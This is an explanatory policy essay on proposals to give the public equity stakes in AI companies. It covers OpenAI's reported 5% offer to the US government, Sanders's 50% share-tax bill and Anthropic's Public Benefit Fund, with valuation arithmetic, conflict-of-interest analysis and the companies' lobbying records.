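Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately suggesting to the Trump administration since early 2025 that the government own part of the AI industry, according to Nolan (2026), in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*. OpenAI published a version of the idea on 6 April 2026 in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which proposed a public wealth fund. Such a fund holds shares or other assets for citizens and pays out or spends the returns. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the fund would invest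 in AI companies and the broader economy, and that OpenAI admitted the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". OpenAI also raised the possibility of reforming taxes on capital.

Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that some critics called the paper's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". These critics complained that a debate over dividends from superintelligence does nothing to restrict the models companies are selling now, and that the paper might displace efforts to do so.

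On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger transfer, a 50% tax that companies would pay in shares (Fortune, 2026). He introduced it later that month in his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. The government would receive votes and board seats, and would spend the income on cash payments to citizens and on public goods. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, also wanted the government to take half of the companies' equity. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

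Altman approached Sanders privately, and the two met just after the announcement, according to the Associated Press (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Altman also discussed a government stake with senior officials in Washington that week. On 5 June Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in the industry. People in the industry guessed that companies would donate between 1% and 5%. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had not expected the remark and was not discussing equity with the administration.

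Trump's version was voluntary, while Sanders's was compulsory. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that neither version had settled who would run the fund or how a dividend would reach households. The Sanders bill had not become law by December.

### The July talks

The 5% figure became public on 2 July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested it in talks with the administration. OpenAI would donate the shares to the government, according to The Next Web (2026). The aim was for other leading AI companies to give similar stakes. Axios reported that the shares might go into Trump accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

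The administration had already taken stakes in other companies. It took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 under a law that subsidises chip factories, and in May 2026 it took stakes in nine companies developing quantum computers. U.S. Steel gave it a "golden share", which lets the government veto plant closures and some other decisions, to win approval for a merger with Nippon Steel. In each case the company received a subsidy or an approval that officials already had the power to grant. A gift of shares from OpenAI would probably need an act of Congress, and nobody has said publicly what the company would get in return.

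By early December neither OpenAI nor the White House had announced an agreement. In August OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) had announced a much smaller step, grants to 14 independent projects, which fulfilled the April paper's promise to help others test its proposals.

### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic started with cash, committing $200 million in June to studying and addressing the economic effects of AI. It also launched Claude Corps, a fellowship that pays people to work in nonprofits. At least 400 host nonprofits will each receive $10,000 and free use of Claude, according to Fortune (2026). These grants total about $4 million, not counting the fellows' wages or the cost of the free service.

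On 18 October, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% by which the company's value rises above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and Anthropic gave AI's effects on workers as an example of a problem the fund might address.

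The 2% steps could add very different amounts to the fund, depending on how Anthropic measures each 50% rise in its value. If it measures from the previous step, a tenfold increase in value would trigger five steps and bring the fund to 15% of the company. If it measures from the original baseline, the same increase would trigger 18 steps and bring the fund to 41%. Either way, the board can decline to add anything.

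Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so the shares will stay within Anthropic at the transfer. Accountants normally treat shares that a subsidiary holds in its parent as if the parent had bought them back. Other stockholders therefore give up nothing until the fund donates shares or sells them to pay for its programmes. Delaware law also generally prevents a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary it controls, so the fund gives nobody outside Anthropic a say in how the company is run.

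Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it lets the fund move between different kinds of giving. A charity would have faced more rules. American law bars charities from supporting political candidates and limits their lobbying, and state attorneys general can sue if managers misuse the assets. Anthropic has promised that none of the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political donations, but no charity regulator will enforce that promise. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, is a charity, and the attorneys general supervise it.

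EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 21 October that the transfer still needed stockholder approval and that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The vote should be easy to win, because the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, gives a company belonging to the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters once the shares are listed. It also says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, will generally elect a majority of the board. The directors who decide on the 2% steps will therefore answer mainly to trustees who lose no money if the fund grows. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to SmartAsset, a financial-advice site.

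Anthropic says that its public benefit fund and earlier pledges by individuals together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and about half of the employees take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to donate. Donors can choose different causes, so most of the 20% will not go through a single fund with a single purpose.

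### How much the offers are worth

In March 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, which makes a 5% stake worth $42.6 billion and a 50% stake worth $426 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, valued 5% of Anthropic at $48.25 billion in July. After the first day of trading in November, the Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion, which would make 5% worth about $87 billion.

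| Proposal | Share of the company | Value | Who would hold the shares | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 | About 26% | About $130 billion (October 2025) | A charity | Complete |
| OpenAI's offer to the government | 5% | $42.6 billion (March 2026 valuation) | A public wealth fund | In talks, with no agreement announced |
| Sanders bill, applied to OpenAI | 50% | $426 billion (March 2026 valuation) | A federal fund with votes | Not law |
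| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5%, with possible steps of 2% | $48.25 billion (July 2026 valuation) | A company that Anthropic owns | Announced, subject to stockholder approval |

Divided among about 340 million Americans, OpenAI's 5% comes to $125 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year, each person would receive $5 annually. Sanders's office valued its fund at $7 trillion, or about $20,600 a person, which would pay about $820 a year at the same rate. Alaska's oil-financed fund paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. For Sanders's fund to be worth $7 trillion, the tax would have to fall on companies worth about $14 trillion. That is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic are worth together, so much of the money would have to come from larger technology companies.

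If the leading laboratories gave away 5% of their shares, the gift would be generous by the standards of corporate philanthropy, but it could not replace many people's wages. The money could matter more if it went only to workers who had lost their jobs. Paying out 4% of the value of OpenAI's 5% each year would provide $1.7 billion, enough to give 100,000 people $17,000 each.

### Shares, taxes and royalties

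Some critics quoted by Axios thought there were simpler ways to share the money, such as a share of each company's pre-tax income or a tax on tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure and sell their service. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called for simply taxing the companies.

The choice affects when the public is paid and how much risk it takes. Suppose a hypothetical AI company is worth $800 billion, has annual sales of $40 billion and makes no profit. In ten years it may succeed and be worth $4 trillion, with annual sales of $600 billion and profits of $200 billion, or fail and be worth $40 billion, with sales of $30 billion and no profit.

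| What the public receives | Today | If the company succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the shares (total value) | $40 billion | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| An extra 5% tax on profits (each year) | $0 | $10 billion | $0 |
| A royalty of 1% of sales (each year) | $0.4 billion | $6 billion | $0.3 billion |

A tax on profits brings in nothing while a company is losing money, which could be when its products are putting people out of work. Shares have value from the start because investors pay for profits they expect later. But the public can spend that value only when the company pays a dividend or the fund sells shares. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, mentioned both options for Anthropic's fund in ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026). If the fund sells early, it has cash to spend but gives up any larger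 gain from holding the shares. A royalty is steadier than either a profits tax or shares, and a company cannot reduce it by reporting lower profits.

The valuation is a risk. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's shares would have no agreed market price until the company listed, so the government could not be sure how much they were worth.

Congress can raise a tax in any year without the company's consent, whereas a donated stake is fixed at the start. The stake also tends to shrink as a percentage, because companies issue new shares when they raise money. If OpenAI issued a quarter more shares, the public's 5% would become 4%, although the stake would keep its value if the new investors paid a fair price. Even after a company donated shares, a later Congress could still pass the 50% tax, just as a later parliament ended BHP's immunity after BHP gave away its Ok Tedi shares.

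Supporters of a fund often cite Norway and Alaska. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a newsletter essay opposing the idea, objects that AI companies are very unlike the industries that finance such funds. Norway and Alaska own the oil under their land or sea, and they put income from a resource that will run out into a wide range of investments. A fund of donated AI shares would start out invested in a few companies in one industry. OpenAI's April paper partly met this objection by proposing that the fund also invest in the broader economy. To do that with donated shares, the fund would have to sell many of them.

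### What a government shareholder could lose by regulating

In July the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. Axios therefore saw a conflict of interest in the offer of shares, as did Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

The size of the conflict depends on how large a stake the government holds. Suppose officials delay a model and OpenAI's value falls by 2%, or $17 billion. A government with a 5% stake loses about $0.9 billion, and one with a 50% stake loses $8.5 billion. But the federal government also taxes corporate profits at 21%, so if the $17 billion represents lost after-tax profits, it loses about $4.5 billion in future tax revenue even without shares. A 5% stake therefore adds about a fifth to that loss, while a 50% stake almost triples it.

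This comparison probably understates the effect of a small stake. When a delay sends OpenAI's customers to a competitor, the competitor pays tax on the profits, so the Treasury may lose little revenue. A government that owned shares in OpenAI alone would lose on its stake, and it would have a reason to hold back the competitor's model too. Equal stakes in every leading laboratory would remove that reason, but the government would then gain from keeping newcomers out. David Sherman, a strategist at the computing network io.net, told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". His company sells computing power outside the big providers and stands to lose from such an arrangement.

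Who receives the money also matters. A loss of $0.9 billion would hardly be noticed in a federal budget of about $7 trillion, but if the shares were in millions of children's accounts, parents could see the balance fall on the day a regulator acted. The states that sued the tobacco companies later asked a court to protect Philip Morris from bankruptcy because their budgets depended on its payments.

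A fund could reduce the conflict by holding non-voting shares, investing across the whole economy, or having managers whom the officials responsible for AI cannot instruct. In the same week as the July report, Altman proposed that an international forum led by the United States set standards for AI. Axios suggested this might let the government invest while being less involved in regulation, although American officials would still help lead the forum.

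Sanders's bill starts from the opposite view, that ownership should bring control. With half the votes and seats on the board, the government could stop a dangerous release as an owner, without having to win a case against the company. Officials would still have to weigh safety against the returns of a fund that pays benefits to every citizen. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, published in *The Nation*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) replied that critics of government stakes overlook the "civic dividends" of public ownership. Chaudhry told Nolan that the public deserves "both a voice and a material stake", but the 5% offer, as reported, would mainly provide the stake.

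The Intel deal may push officials towards more like it. The government's Intel shares had risen nearly 400% by July, although chip stocks in general had also soared. The gain makes another stake easier to defend, but it doesn't show whether the government would be willing to hurt a company in which it owns shares.

### Were the offers meant to prevent regulation?

Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic made its offer conditional on lighter rules. The closest is Nolan's report that Altman brought up the government stake in June "as part of broader talks about AI regulation". Discussing two subjects at the same meeting does not make one a condition of the other, though it would be an easy way to imply a connection.

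The companies give other reasons. Altman has argued that a financial interest in OpenAI is the best way for the public to share in the gains from AI, according to two people who described the talks to the Financial Times. Anthropic says its fund will let it pursue its mission in ways that do not fit inside a business, and that the pace of AI progress may require bolder responses to job losses than the research it already pays for. Both companies expect their products to cause some of the harm the money would relieve.

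Critics doubt the offers for different reasons. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's proposal looked like a PR stunt, and one who holds shares in both companies called it a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggested that the companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. With the last two, the companies would be seeking government help rather than trying to avoid interference, since a government that owns shares in a struggling company has a reason to rescue it. The psychologist Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's commitment but found it too abstract to judge.

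If the only benefit were protection against Sanders's bill, a company would lose by giving away 5% of its shares unless the bill had more than a one-in-ten chance of passing. Even if the company puts the chance at 20%, the gift has to lower it to about 10.5% to break even. A Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill.

The dispute over model releases is a more plausible motive, because officials could act on it immediately, without Congress. But the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable model on 1 July, about three weeks after the report that Anthropic was not discussing equity. This suggests that a company did not need to offer shares to get a restriction removed, though the two companies' models and disputes differed.

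Both companies also made their offers close to a stock-market listing. OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially to list in June, a week apart, and Anthropic announced its fund eight days before it published its prospectus. Ritter said the early announcement would help investors "know what they're buying". Committing 5% before listing also puts the cost on a company's existing owners, because new investors will pay less for each share if they expect the fund to sell or donate its stock. If the company makes the same gift after listing, people who have just bought shares at full price can complain and sue.

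Public hostility to AI was growing throughout this period, and in April someone attacked Altman's home. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, placed the pledge in the context of "increasingly negative public reactions" to AI. A company that wants to be liked by customers, recruits and jurors has a reason to give money away whether or not a bill is pending. That motive is the hardest to separate from a wish to avoid regulation, since the same goodwill would serve both.

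### What the two companies ask of lawmakers

A company that offered shares as a substitute for regulation would probably oppose new rules. OpenAI has opposed some and accepted others. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models write safety plans and let the state sue them, and argued that Congress should set the rules. In March 2025 it asked the White House for federal override of state AI laws. That August, while California was considering a milder successor, SB 53, it asked the governor to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had already accepted similar federal or European commitments. Altman said in the Financial Times, a few days before the stake became public, that elected representatives "must make the rules".

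Anthropic has been more willing to support legislation. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and earlier that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets the goal of safe practices "enforced by regulation". But in 2024 the company worked to weaken SB 1047, asking for changes that would have stopped the state from suing before any harm had occurred. After the legislature adopted several of its suggestions, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both companies supported New York's RAISE Act when the governor signed it in December 2025, but still wanted a federal law.

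A company can benefit from supporting a rule as well as from opposing one. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Philip Morris faced the same charge over the 2009 tobacco law. The accusation against Anthropic is weaker because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which are Anthropic and its largest competitors. The threshold helps small companies more than it hurts them.

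The two companies' positions on sharing the wealth are closer. Axios reports that Anthropic has proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments before AI costs them income, with priority for those in the most exposed jobs. OpenAI's public wealth fund has much the same purpose. Neither company has endorsed a compulsory transfer close to the scale of Sanders's bill.

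Both companies also have ties to groups that spend money on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped finance Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single national standard in place of state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The political spending ban in Anthropic's new fund covers only the shares the fund holds, so the company can still make such donations from its own accounts.
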